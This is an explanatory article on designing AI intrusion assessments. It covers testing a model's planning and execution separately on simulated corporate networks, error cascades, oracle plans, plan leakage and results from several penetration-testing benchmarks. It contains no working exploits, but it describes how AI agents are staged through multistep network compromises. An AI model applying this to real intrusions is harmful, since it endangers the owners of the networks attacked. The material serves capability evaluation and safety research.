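# Testing planning and execution separately in AI intrusion assessments

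## Why a failed intrusion test does not show which skill was missing

An AI intrusion assessment measures how far an AI system can get in breaking into a computer network. Evaluators build a private simulation of a company-style network (a cyber range), place the system at a starting point and give it an objective, such as taking control of a particular server. They usually record each attempt as a success or a failure, sometimes with a count of the steps completed. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because the system may have chosen the wrong steps, or chosen the right ones and carried them out badly. These two cases support different conclusions about the system and about how much it would have to improve to succeed.

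### The intrusion and the agent

An intrusion usually takes several stages, each using what the previous one produced. The attacker begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out what systems, services and weaknesses the target has. One weakness gives a foothold on one machine, that machine yields passwords or other credentials, and the credentials open further machines until the attacker reaches the one they want. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range with this structure, The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of a whole corporate network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps.

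The agent that attempts an intrusion combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop. The model reads and produces text. The scaffold runs the model's command on a real machine, returns the output and asks for the next command, until the agent reaches the objective or exhausts its budget. A capable model can therefore fail because its scaffold is weak. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI acknowledges that its simple scaffold, together with a cap on the amount of text per task, artificially lowers success rates on its shorter tests.

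Within the agent, the planner decides which step to take next and why, and the executor turns that step into working commands or code. Some agents use a separate program for each job, but often one model does both in a single stretch of text. In that case, "planner" and "executor" are names for functions, and the evaluator needs a rule to separate them.

Planning and execution errors both occur in practice, and a pass-or-fail record counts both simply as failures. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that repeatedly tried to log in to a machine without credentials, when the information it needed was in web services it had not yet examined. That looks like a planning error. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports agents that produced malformed attack inputs even though the correct vulnerability was available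 to them, which looks like an execution error.

### The error cascade

Suppose an intrusion has three steps. The agent must find which of a dozen servers runs an outdated program, use the flaw in that program to get an account on the server, and use the account to open a customer database. Agent A finds the right server in 20 of 100 attempts and succeeds nine times in ten at each later step it reaches, so it gets an account in 18 attempts and opens the database in about 16. Agent B finds the server in 90 attempts and gets an account in 81, but opens the database in only one in five of those, which is also about 16.

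An evaluator who records only end-to-end success (reaching the final objective from the starting position with neither planning nor execution supplied) cannot tell A from B. A rarely got far enough to try opening a database, so someone who looks only at the last line of its scoresheet, 16 databases opened in 100 attempts, might wrongly conclude that it is bad at databases. This is an error cascade, in which an early failure prevents later skills from being tested and so lowers their scores.

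In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI test range centred on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-IT part of the range, so the result measured very little about its skill at industrial attacks, and AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness in that area. AISI reported that by May a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

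Shao and colleagues built a task to measure how much of a failure rate a cascade can account for, where failing an early step prevents the agent from completing later ones. The agent must observe a generated value, work through a series of intermediate actions and then reuse the value, so the task is meant to test whether the agent can hold on to information. They added milestones, which are intermediate results that can be checked. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 5 of 15 runs, against 15 of 15 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Flash observed the value in only 6 runs, and it finished 5 of those. Nine of its ten failures therefore came before the task could test its memory, although its completion rate alone would make its memory seem poor.

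Fifteen runs is a small sample, but a larger follow-up on the same task had a similar result. Of the 210 Flash runs that observed the value, 205 finished. The newer Gemini 3.7 Flash observed the value in 249 runs but finished only 90 of them. Both counts include runs with and without a hint from the evaluators. The two models had the same task and scaffold, but most of the older model's failures came before it observed the value, while most of the newer model's came after. A diagnosis made for one model can therefore be wrong for its successor.

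Yu and colleagues tested five open-source penetration-testing agents on known web vulnerabilities. Whenever an agent failed at reconnaissance by not identifying the vulnerability, they gave it the correct identifier and let it continue. In 51 cases, the agent then exploited the target. The paper's results for 50 shared targets imply 116 reconnaissance failures in 250 attempts. If all 51 cases come from those attempts, more than four in ten of the reconnaissance failures hid an ability to exploit the target.

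Neither study separates planning from execution, though. Milestones show where a run stopped, and Shao and colleagues treat their reading of the transcripts as a hypothesis about the cause. Yu and colleagues separate reconnaissance from exploitation, but each stage involves both choosing what to do and running commands. Agent A might fail to find the outdated server because it never surveys all twelve, or because it surveys them with a faulty command. To tell which, an evaluator has to test the model with either the planning or the execution done for it.

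### Two tests and four combinations

An oracle here is a source of correct answers or reliable actions that replaces one part of the system under test. In an oracle-planner test, the evaluators supply a correct plan and the model must carry it out. In an oracle-executor test, the model chooses the steps and a reliable executor, such as a human expert or a well-tested program, carries them out. Planning and execution can each come from the model or from an oracle, so there are four possible set-ups.

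| Planning | Execution | Name | Where a failure points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | End-to-end test | Planning, execution, the scaffold or the range |
| Supplied | Model | Oracle-planner test | Execution |
| Model | Supplied | Oracle-executor test | Planning |
| Supplied | Supplied | Environment check | The range, the plan or the supplied executor |

The last column is valid only if the supplied part is correct. If the supplied plan is missing a step, a good executor will appear to lack skill.

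An oracle-planner test might give agent A the instruction to survey every server for outdated software. If A then finds the right machine, its earlier problem was probably in choosing what to do. If it still fails, it is carrying out the survey incorrectly. In an oracle-executor test, A instead decides what to look for, and a reliable program runs the survey and returns the results.

Most published results on large ranges belong to the first row. The most demanding so far comes from Zero Energy, a hardened range that AISI reported on in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the agents received only the objective. With the models' cyber safeguards disabled, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*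 (2026). The pass rate alone does not show whether Sol never settled on a workable route or settled on one but could not build the tools for it.

The fourth row tests no model. It combines a correct plan with a reliable executor, so only the range or the supplied parts can fail, and it should succeed almost every time. Suppose it succeeds in only 80 runs of 100 because a simulated server sometimes fails to start. The same fault will lower the other three scores, and the evaluator will blame the model for it. Shao and colleagues guard against this by verifying a working solution for every task before any model attempts it. They also log breakdowns of the test equipment separately from the agent's failures; there were seven such breakdowns in one study of 276 runs.

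Passing the environment check proves only that the intended route is open. It does not rule out an unintended shortcut like the one in Zero Energy. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than intended. A scripted run along a known route could easily have succeeded without anyone noticing the extra access. Zero Energy poses a second difficulty because AISI did not deliberately plant a route to compromise, so there is no correct plan to supply. For a range like this, the second and fourth rows of the table stay empty until a person or a model has found a way through.

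Once all four rows are filled, an evaluator can compare the success rates and ask how much of the end-to-end shortfall comes from each job. Using these rates to predict a full compromise also requires the transport assumption, which is that success rates measured from prepared states also hold, or set an upper limit, in the states an agent reaches by itself.

### Oracles before cybersecurity

This method comes from machine learning, where researchers have long replaced one component of a system with correct answers to see whether that component was the bottleneck. Two examples from 2023 and 2024 correspond roughly to the two tests above, but their scores are from models that are now well out of date.

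*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,294 real problems reported in public Python projects. A project typically holds thousands of files, far more than a model could then read at once, so the researchers used an ordinary keyword search to look for the relevant ones. With this search, Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the problems. It resolved 4.8% when the researchers instead gave it exactly the files that the human fix had edited, which they called "oracle" retrieval, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the edited lines and their surroundings.

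File selection was a real obstacle, since at one common setting the keyword search missed every relevant file in almost half of the cases. It was still the smaller obstacle, because Claude 2 failed on more than 95% of problems even when given the right files. Jimenez and colleagues add two cautions that also apply to a supplied attack plan. The setting is less realistic because an engineer would not know beforehand which files to edit, and the oracle is not quite perfect because the edited files may lack context that the model needs. *SWE-Opt* (2026), a benchmark for making code run faster, still uses this comparison, comparing the files from the developer's patch with those found by the same kind of keyword search.

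SWE-bench gave the model part of the answer to "where should I work?" and left it to do the work, whereas the 2024 example supplies the execution. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) introduced SeeAct, an agent that performs everyday tasks on websites. OpenAI's GPT-4V looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, and a second stage, grounding, works out which button or field the description refers to. In the oracle condition, human annotators did the grounding by reading the description and identifying the intended action. On 90 tasks on live websites, the success rate rose from 37.8% (34 tasks) with the best automatic grounding to 51.1% (46 tasks) with human grounding.

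Zheng and colleagues stress how much grounding still reduces performance, and the gap did widen on longer tasks, where, they explain, grounding errors carry over to later steps. But 44 tasks still failed when a person interpreted every instruction, and the choice of action is the more likely cause of those failures. The study also shows how the scoring rule can distort a test of planning. When the researchers compared each step with one recorded human path, the oracle version completed only 13.3% of tasks. Much of the difference from 51.1% arises because a website usually allows more than one good way to do something, as a network often does.

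Ground-truth substitution replaces one stage's output with the correct output while the rest of the system runs as before. It is easy to confuse with ablation, the more familiar experiment in which researchers remove a component and measure how far performance falls. Yu and colleagues do both. They use substitution when they insert the correct vulnerability, and ablation when they remove a library of verified attack knowledge. Without the library, the exploitation success of one agent, Hexstrike-AI running on Gemini 3 Pro, falls from 81.4% to 61.4%. That 20-point drop measures what the existing library contributes. To identify a bottleneck, researchers would need to know how much a perfect library would add, which the ablation does not measure.

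Ablation, which means removing a component and retesting, would not show whether an intrusion agent was weak at planning or execution. An agent without its planner has no plan to carry out, and one without its executor cannot act on its plan. Both would score zero, whichever skill the model lacked.

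## Deciding where planning ends and execution begins

Suppose an agent has a working account for a customer database but tries it on the wrong server. One evaluator might call this a planning error, because the agent chose a bad target. Another might call it an execution error, because logging in to the database was the right step and the agent only got the address wrong. In an oracle test, the evaluator has to settle this by deciding whether the supplied plan includes the address. The evaluator should decide before running anything, because the choice affects the scores, and changing it after seeing the results could make the same model look weak at either planning or execution.

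### A ladder of plan detail

A plan can describe one step at several levels of detail. The table below shows this for opening the customer database, the last step of the earlier three-step example.

| Level | What the plan contains | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Obtain the customer records | Choose an approach, find the target and do everything below |
| Technique | Log in with an account the agent already holds | Work out which machine and which account |
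| Concrete task on a named host | Log in to server DB-2 with the account from the web server and read the customer table | Choose a tool and find the remaining details |
| Parameters | The same task, with the address, account name, password and table name | Write a command in the correct form and fix it if it fails |
| Exact command | The finished command | Submit it unchanged and read the result |

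If the plan states only the objective, the test is an ordinary end-to-end test. If the plan also names the technique, the test largely measures reconnaissance and the ability to recognise where a known method applies. A plan that specifies the concrete task comes closest to testing what people usually mean by execution, although the model must still notice, for example, that the account has no rights on DB-2. If the plan also gives the parameters, the test mainly measures tool use and syntax. Supplying the exact command tests hardly any skill, but it is a useful check because a failure points to a problem with the scaffold or the range, or to the model refusing to act.

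In an oracle-executor test, the model plans down to the chosen level of detail and a reliable executor handles everything below it. The test that supplies the plan and has the model execute it must use the same level. If the supplied plan includes the parameters and the reliable executor also looks them up, neither test measures whether the model can find them. A model that is bad at finding parameters could then score well on both tests and still fail end to end.

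Extra detail can change a score substantially. In *AgentCyberRange*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested agents on web applications and simulated company networks with three levels of information. At the first level, the agent received only a web application's address or a network's entry point. The second level added the pages that contained weaknesses or a map of the network, and the third added the type of each weakness or specific vulnerabilities and hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold solved 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks, and with more concrete hints it solved 33.0% and 46.3%. Unlike the table, these levels give the location of a weakness before the technique, so an evaluator should list what the plan contains rather than rely on the name of a level.

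More detailed instructions do not always help an agent. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compares detailed and concise instructions for agents that operate graphical interfaces. Across 1,859 matched pairs, the detailed instructions led to 639 successes and the concise ones to 655, a difference that chance could explain. Agents with detailed instructions covered about three percentage points more of the prescribed route, so a score based on prescribed steps would have shown a benefit that the success rate did not. An agent can see less of a network than of an ordinary interface, so the same detail probably helps more in an intrusion.

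The scaffold can also handle part of execution while the plan stays the same. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) varied how a web agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5-nano expressed its actions. When the agent had to write out each action and its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2% when it picked from a numbered list of valid actions. The list did not improve the agent's judgement, since it tended to pick arbitrarily when uncertain. Ready-made command templates in an attack scaffold provide similar help, so an evaluator should count them as part of execution supplied by the scaffold.

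### Activities that fit neither side

Reconnaissance, reading tool output, tracking what the agent has gained and recovering from failure all involve both planning and execution. One way to classify a mistake is to ask whether correcting it would change the plan at the chosen level of detail. If the plan names hosts but not parameters, trying the wrong host is a planning error and mistyping a table name is an execution error.

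Reconnaissance needs extra care because its results go into the plan. If the evaluator supplies a plan that names DB-2, the system being tested doesn't have to find DB-2. The evaluator can either accept that the test leaves out this skill or make the search a separate task, as PentestEval does by dividing a penetration test into six stages and scoring each one.

Someone or something also has to interpret the output of each command. If a human expert carries out the model's step and replies that the account works but cannot read the customer table, the expert has interpreted the output as well as executed the step. If the expert returns the raw output, the model has to interpret it. The evaluator should decide in advance what form the reply will take.

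Having a person run the commands does not by itself make a test an oracle-executor test. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace (2026) tested the older version of PentestGPT, a penetration-testing agent with separate model sessions for planning, writing commands and reading output. A human ran each proposed command and returned its full output, including errors. Lovelace calls this person "only an executor", but in the sense used here the executor is the model, because it writes the commands.

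Tracking passwords, accounts and open sessions is harder to classify as planning or execution, and the choice can reverse a study's conclusion. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, read the logs of 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five systems. They attributed 42% of the failures to capability gaps, such as missing tools, malformed commands and misread output, and 58% to complexity barriers, such as committing too early to one route. The complexity barriers include the 18% of failures in which an agent lost track of something it had already found, such as a password. If memory is counted separately, complexity barriers fall to 40%, slightly below capability gaps. There is a good case for counting it separately, since Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, identify memory management as a key influence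 on performance across 15 penetration-testing frameworks.

Whether recovering from a failure counts as planning or execution depends on what the agent changes. Correcting a rejected command is execution, while giving up on a server and trying another is planning. Researchers do not agree on a general rule. Aghzal and colleagues treat replanning as a third skill beside planning and execution, whereas *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) groups error recovery with strategic planning and has separate categories for memory and real-time response. An evaluator who supplies a plan also has to say whether anyone will revise it when a step fails. If nobody does, the model must either replan or stop, and the test no longer measures execution alone.

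### Planner, executor and perceptor

A third component can take some of the work from the planner and executor. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, divide a penetration-testing system into a planner, an executor and a perceptor. The perceptor converts output, such as a long scan report or an error message, into a form the planner can use.

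Their own system, CheckMate, uses classical planning, an older AI method in which every action has listed preconditions and effects. For instance, one action discovers a web application, and that discovery is a precondition for the actions that examine it. A planning program lists the currently possible actions, and a language model picks one. An agent carries it out, and the perceptor adds the result to the record of known facts. The cycle repeats until the system reaches its goal or runs out of actions.

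Wang and colleagues compared CheckMate with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 120 targets from Vulhub, a public collection of deliberately vulnerable software. CheckMate obtained an interactive session with ordinary user privileges in 88% of its attempts, and they report that it improved success over Claude Code by more than 20%. On 20 tasks that both could complete, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes, 53% cheaper and 54% faster than Claude Code. When the researchers ran tasks three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code succeeded in all three attempts on 75% of tasks.

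These results do not measure the value of better planning alone. CheckMate's planner fills in the command parameters, and each predefined action comes with a command structure, so the supplied detail extends well below the concrete-task level of the ladder. The comparison changed the planner, the templates and how output is read all at once, so any of them could account for the gain. Vulhub targets are also mostly single applications, which require less long-range planning than a network does.

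### Coding failures from logs

Reading the logs of failed runs and labelling the cause takes less work than building an oracle. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026) did this for an attack agent with three roles. The orchestrator plans and proposes commands, the executor runs them, and the validator checks the output against a success criterion and decides whether to continue, retry or stop. A malformed command is labelled an execution failure, even though the orchestrator wrote it and the executor ran it as given.

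The agent attempted two scenarios that involved moving between machines in a simulated company network. In one mode, a human expert supplied an ordered list of subtasks and a check for each. In another, the model wrote its own list from the objective, and in the fully autonomous mode it also did the reconnaissance. Five language models read each log, and each chose one main cause from seven: planning, action execution, state tracking, recovery, validation or framework, environment, and other. The table counts the leading diagnosis for 23 runs by four models.

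| Who supplied the subtasks | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | Execution 3; execution/planning tie 1 | Planning 2; recovery 1; planning/recovery tie 1 |
| Model, from the objective | Planning 4 | Execution 3; execution/planning tie 1 |
| Model, after its own reconnaissance | Planning 2; recovery 1; planning/framework tie 1 | Planning 3 |

In scenario 1, most of the failures that remained after the expert supplied the subtasks were in execution, as expected. In scenario 2, the judges attributed failures to planning and recovery even though the expert had supplied the subtasks there too. They cited credentials and permissions that the agent never verified. A list of subtasks leaves such checks to the agent, so it can still make planning errors within each subtask.

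The counts cannot show how common each failure is, because Lohrasbi and colleagues selected the run with the most progress for each configuration. They had no human labels to check the judges against, and in 11 of the 23 runs the leading diagnosis had three votes or fewer. The judges also said that the validator or the surrounding framework had contributed in 72% to 100% of their judgements, depending on the setting. The study presents its findings as diagnostic, not as demonstrated causes.

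People find this kind of labelling difficult too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), annotators independently labelled agent logs, and their agreement score was 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 failures from an existing labelled collection of general assistant tasks and considered the labels uncertain in 14. In one run, a coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that did not exist, and the browsing agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. Both made a mistake, and a log cannot show which correction would have saved the run.

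Classifying failures from logs is observation, whereas supplying a component is an experiment. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes correlational from interventional evidence. Ma and colleagues use both. They treat each diagnosis as a hypothesis, edit the suspect instruction or plan, rerun the task from that point and see whether the outcome changes. This turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts on two sets of assistant tasks into successes. Sometimes any of several edits could rescue the same run, so the failure had no single cause.

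After coding the failures, Deng and colleagues also tested a remedy by giving PentestGPT the tool documentation it lacked. Its completion rate on 104 web challenges rose from 27% to 38%. This confirms that missing knowledge caused some failures, but the documentation eliminated only about 15% of them, while the coding had classed 68% of failures on those challenges as capability gaps. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 68% covers five systems and documentation is only one possible remedy. Still, an evaluator could not have predicted the size of the improvement from the labels.

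### Choosing the line from the question

The evaluator should supply what the hypothetical attacker would already have and leave the rest to the model. If the assessment is meant to test whether a model could do the technical work for someone who already knows which machines to attack and in what order, the plan should name each concrete task and its target host, but give no further detail. If that person knows only the general method, the plan should specify only the techniques.

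If an assessment concerns attackers who already have reliable tools, planning should end where those tools take over. In Incalmo, for example, a model chooses tasks from a fixed vocabulary and software turns them into commands, so a planning test built on it should score the choice of tasks and ignore command syntax. A developer deciding whether to improve a model's memory needs a different division, with memory as a separate component that the evaluator can supply or withhold.

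Before the first run, the evaluator should write down the chosen level, who handles each of the four awkward activities, and how a few borderline mistakes would be classified. Two people can then independently sort a sample of old logs to check whether the rule is clear enough. If two levels are equally defensible for the question, the evaluator should run the test at both and report both scores.

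## Supplying a correct plan and testing execution

In an oracle-planner test, the evaluator starts with a complete solution that an expert knows works and writes it out at the chosen level of detail. Most of the effort goes into this plan, which must have no gaps but must not be so detailed that a weak model can pass by copying it.

### Preparing the plan

Whoever built the range can usually supply the solution, because they planted the weaknesses. If nobody planted a route, the evaluator needs the record of a successful attempt, with the dead ends removed. In *AutoPenBench*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) worked out solutions for 33 deliberately vulnerable systems. They counted between 3 and 19 commands in one efficient solution for each system, and point out that other solutions may be just as correct.

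The evaluator then has to run the solution in the same environment that the model will face. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from professional "capture the flag" competitions, in which the player breaks into something and retrieves a secret string, the flag. The researchers added a solution script to every task. Automatic checks run the scripts to confirm that each task still works, and also confirm that the task's server is reachable. Yu and colleagues destroyed and rebuilt each target before every run, so nothing left over from one attempt could affect the next.

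A working script verifies the range but not the plan, and the model is given the plan, not the script. A colleague who did not build the range should therefore test the plan by following it with no other knowledge of the target. Whenever the colleague has to ask a question, the evaluator must decide whether the missing detail belongs to execution at the chosen level or is a gap in the plan.

For the customer-database example, a plan that names concrete tasks and hosts could look like this. The model sees only the middle column.

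| Step | Text of the plan | How the evaluator checks it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Confirm that server WEB-7 runs the outdated program | The model reports the correct version |
| 2 | Use the flaw in that program to get an account on WEB-7 | A session opens on WEB-7 |
| 3 | Log in to DB-2 with the account from WEB-7 and read the customer table | The model returns a record planted for the test |

The size of the steps matters as well as their wording. Gioacchini and colleagues describe each solution with two sets of milestones: command milestones, which are close to the individual commands, and stage milestones, which cover broad stages such as discovering or entering the target. Their simplest access-control task has eight command milestones and six stage milestones. A plan based on stage milestones leaves the model to choose its tools, whereas one based on command milestones makes many of those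 choices for it. If an evaluator mixes the two in one plan, some steps will be easier than others for reasons unrelated to the attack.

### Delivering the plan

The model can receive the whole plan at the start or one step at a time. The whole plan shows what each step is for and what the next one will need, but the model must keep track of which step it is on, so the test covers memory as well as execution. Later steps can also help with earlier ones. For example, a mention of DB-2 in step 3 reveals from the start that DB-2 exists.

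Giving the agent one step at a time avoids these effects, but someone or something then has to decide when each step has ended. In the human-assisted version of AutoPenBench, the agent decides. It then writes a report, loses the rest of its working memory and waits for the next instruction. If it wrongly believes that it has finished, the error may not show until the next step. An automatic check of the milestone is safer because it is based on the state of the target rather than the agent's judgment.

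The evaluator also has to decide what happens after a failed step. The run can stop, the model can retry up to a fixed limit, or the evaluator can put the environment into the state that success would have produced and let the model continue. Suppose a plan has ten steps and a model has a 90% chance of completing each one, regardless of earlier results. If the first failure ends the run, the model finishes the plan in 0.9¹⁰ of runs, or 35%, and completes 5.9 steps on average. If the evaluator repairs every failure, the model completes 9 steps on average. The same model can therefore score 35%, 59% or 90%, depending on how failures are handled and whether the score counts finished plans or completed steps.

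Stopping at the first failure is better for testing whether a model could complete a plan, while repairing failures is better for finding out which steps are difficult, because every run reaches every step. If the model fails to find a password, the evaluator can simply reveal it. If the model fails to open a session on WEB-7, the evaluator has to open one with the same privileges and leave the server as a successful attack would have left it. Scores from later steps then depend on the transport assumption.

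If the model may retry, it needs the same retry limit as in the end-to-end test. Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees*, returned error messages to the model and marked a task as failed after five invalid commands. The model then chose another task. Switching tasks is reasonable for an attack agent, but it would reintroduce planning into an oracle-planner test, so the model should be able to correct its command but not abandon the step.

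### Scoring the result

The simplest score is the share of runs that reach the final objective. The evaluator should also report how many runs attempted each step and how many completed it, because a percentage without the number of attempts can hide an error cascade. Refusals and scaffold failures each need their own category.

Sometimes a model leaves the plan and reaches the objective by another route. Counting this as a success credits the model's own planning, while counting it as a failure penalizes resourcefulness. The evaluator can record whether the model reached the objective and whether it followed the plan, and report the success rate with and without the runs that departed from the plan.

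An agent can reach a milestone in more ways if the milestone describes a result rather than a command. Gioacchini and colleagues worded theirs so that, for example, any way of obtaining a login would count. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared the agent's log with each milestone, and the researchers could correct its mistakes by hand. The progress rate is the fraction of command milestones reached. Every milestone has equal weight, so a run that completes several easy scans can score higher than one that gets past one difficult obstacle.

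### What a plan can give away

A plan leaks when it contains something the model was supposed to find or produce itself. This can be a reconnaissance finding, such as the name of a vulnerable server, or ready-made attack code.

Cybench contains an example of leaked reconnaissance. Its guided mode divides each task into questions that the model answers in order. One task concerns a website that protects its login with a one-time password. The second question is which file contains the flaw in that protection, and the third question includes the file's name. In an example run from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o answered the second question wrongly and then got the remaining three right, including the flag. Its score of four out of five on the questions is fair, because it answered the second question before seeing the file name. The captured flag is harder to interpret, since the model may have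 needed that name to find it. The second question also revealed that the protection had a flaw.

Even when the plan contains no attack code, a model can find some through a vulnerability's CVE identifier, which is its number in a public catalogue. Attack code for many known vulnerabilities is available online, and the model may have seen it in training or have a module for it in its toolkit. Gioacchini and colleagues included real-world vulnerabilities in AutoPenBench only if Metasploit, a public penetration-testing toolkit, had a ready-made attack for them. Exploiting one of the 11 can therefore mean choosing the right module and filling in its settings. This is a legitimate skill to test, and attackers use such tools, but a high score would be weak evidence that the model can write an attack.

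An evaluator can look for leaks before the main test:

- List every fact and piece of code in the full solution, mark what the chosen level of detail allows, and search the plan for the rest.
- Give the plan to a model with no access to the range and ask it the reconnaissance questions. Ask the same questions without the plan, to see which answers the model knows from training or can guess.
- Change addresses, account names and passwords in a copy of the range, then rerun the test. A plan that specifies only techniques should still work, while one that relies on leaked details will send the model to the wrong place.
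- Run any code in the plan unchanged. If it reaches a milestone by itself, the plan has supplied the execution of that step.

For a step-by-step plan, the evaluator should repeat the second check after adding each step, because an early instruction can be harmless until a later one completes it. Even a plan that passes these checks adds text and structure to the prompt, so the evaluator can use a placebo message to test whether those alone improve the score.

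### Early tests with guidance

Three studies from 2024 and 2025 gave agents partial guidance. The models they tested are now well out of date, so the numbers are more useful for designing tests than for judging the skill of current agents.

Gioacchini and colleagues compared two GPT-4o agents. One worked autonomously, and the other received sub-tasks from a person, such as getting into the target as a particular user or looking for a weak setting. Both had up to 30 steps for the 22 basic exercises and 60 for the 11 real-world vulnerabilities.

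| Tasks solved | Autonomous agent | Human-assisted agent |
|---|---|---|
| 22 basic exercises | 6 (27%) | 13 (59%) |
| 11 real-world vulnerabilities | 1 (9%) | 8 (73%) |
| All 33 | 7 (21%) | 21 (64%) |

The stage-by-stage results on the real-world targets show where much of the gain arose. The autonomous agent always found the target machine but identified the vulnerable application in only 55% of tasks. When it did, it chose the right attack module 83% of the time, but then got the module's settings wrong in 40% of cases. The assisted agent found the vulnerability in every task and exploited it in 82%, although one of those runs reached the step limit before the agent could finish.

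The person did more than supply a correct plan, so 64% is not the agent's success rate with a plan alone. They adapted each sub-task to the agent's last report and could tell it that it had made a mistake, which is help with reading output and recovering from failure. The agent also started each sub-task with its memory cleared, which Gioacchini and colleagues think helped it stay on task. But an instruction to look for a weak setting is vaguer than most plans. A fixed plan could therefore have produced a higher or a lower score.

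Some of the remaining failures look like execution failures. In one exercise, the assisted agent found the vulnerable part of a web application but kept trying a type of attack that did not fit it. However, a single run is weak evidence for such a diagnosis. The autonomous agent failed to exploit a misconfigured scheduled job in the main test, but it succeeded in four of ten runs when the researchers repeated the task with the same settings.

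Cybench's guidance was less adaptable and helped much less. Zhang and colleagues ran eight models on the 40 tasks with and without the sequence of questions. The answer to the final question is always the flag, so they could compare the share of flags captured in each mode. They also recorded the share of all questions each model answered correctly. The table shows four of the eight models, with one attempt per task.

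| Model | Flags without guidance | Flags with guidance | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Guidance raised the average share of flags found across all eight models from 9.7% to 10.9%, or about half a task out of 40. Three of the eight did worse with it. The two modes had different budgets, so the small gain doesn't show that planning was unimportant. Without guidance, a model had 15 steps for the whole task. With guidance, it had five steps per question, including the last one, so it could have the right plan and still run out of steps while carrying it out. When the researchers tested the two best models with four scaffolds and counted the best of three attempts, guidance improved results for six of the eight combinations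 and worsened none.

The hardest Cybench task is closer to a test of execution. The first human team to solve it needed 24 hours and 54 minutes. The guidance specified which kind of cryptographic attack to use, but none of the models could carry it out.

Nakano and colleagues instead restricted the model's choices. They built a tree of 30 attack techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and connected each technique to the ones that could follow it. After each task, the model picked the next one from the permitted list. It also wrote the commands, and a human tester ran them. They compared this system with PentestGPT, in which the model writes and updates its own list of tasks. Both systems attempted ten practice machines with 103 subtasks in total.

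| Model | Subtasks, model's own task list | Subtasks, fixed tree |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 13.5% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 16.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% | 78.6% |

The totals printed for the fixed tree are somewhat lower than these headline figures, at 69, 70 and 75 subtasks, but the results for the individual machines add up to within one subtask of the headline figures.

The small Llama model could evidently produce useful commands for most subtasks when something else guided it. Its score with PentestGPT had hidden this ability, as an error cascade can. GPT-4 gained little and completed five of the ten machines either way, though it needed far fewer queries with the tree.

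The tree is the same for every target and the model still has to choose a path through it, so it is not a correct plan. It also tracks some of the progress that the model would otherwise have to remember. With PentestGPT, the weaker models often rebuilt the task list from scratch and repeated scans they had already done, whereas ordinary code kept the tree up to date. The study therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better choices and how much from better records.

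Using the tree, all three models stopped after four of eight subtasks on one of the two hardest machines and after three of thirteen on the other. Nakano and colleagues attribute one failure to an obscure vulnerability that the agent did not recognise and the other to advanced tool features that it could not use. A target-specific plan would have named the vulnerability, but the agent would still have had to operate the tool.

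### The Cybench questions in 2026

Cybench's whole tasks are now largely too easy for current models, at least when the models have a generous budget. In *CTO*, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) reports that the strongest models solve more than 80% of a set of 33 challenges when they have three attempts at each and hundreds of interactions per attempt. He works for Alias Robotics, which develops its own cybersecurity models, and wanted a test that would still separate the strongest models. He therefore used the 171 guided questions from all 40 tasks, with one attempt per question, at most five steps and no extended reasoning. The model sees the correct answer after each question.

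| Model | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| alias3-max (Alias Robotics) | 56.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 54.4% |
| alias3-mini (Alias Robotics) | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29.2% |
| alias3-micro (Alias Robotics) | 21.1% |

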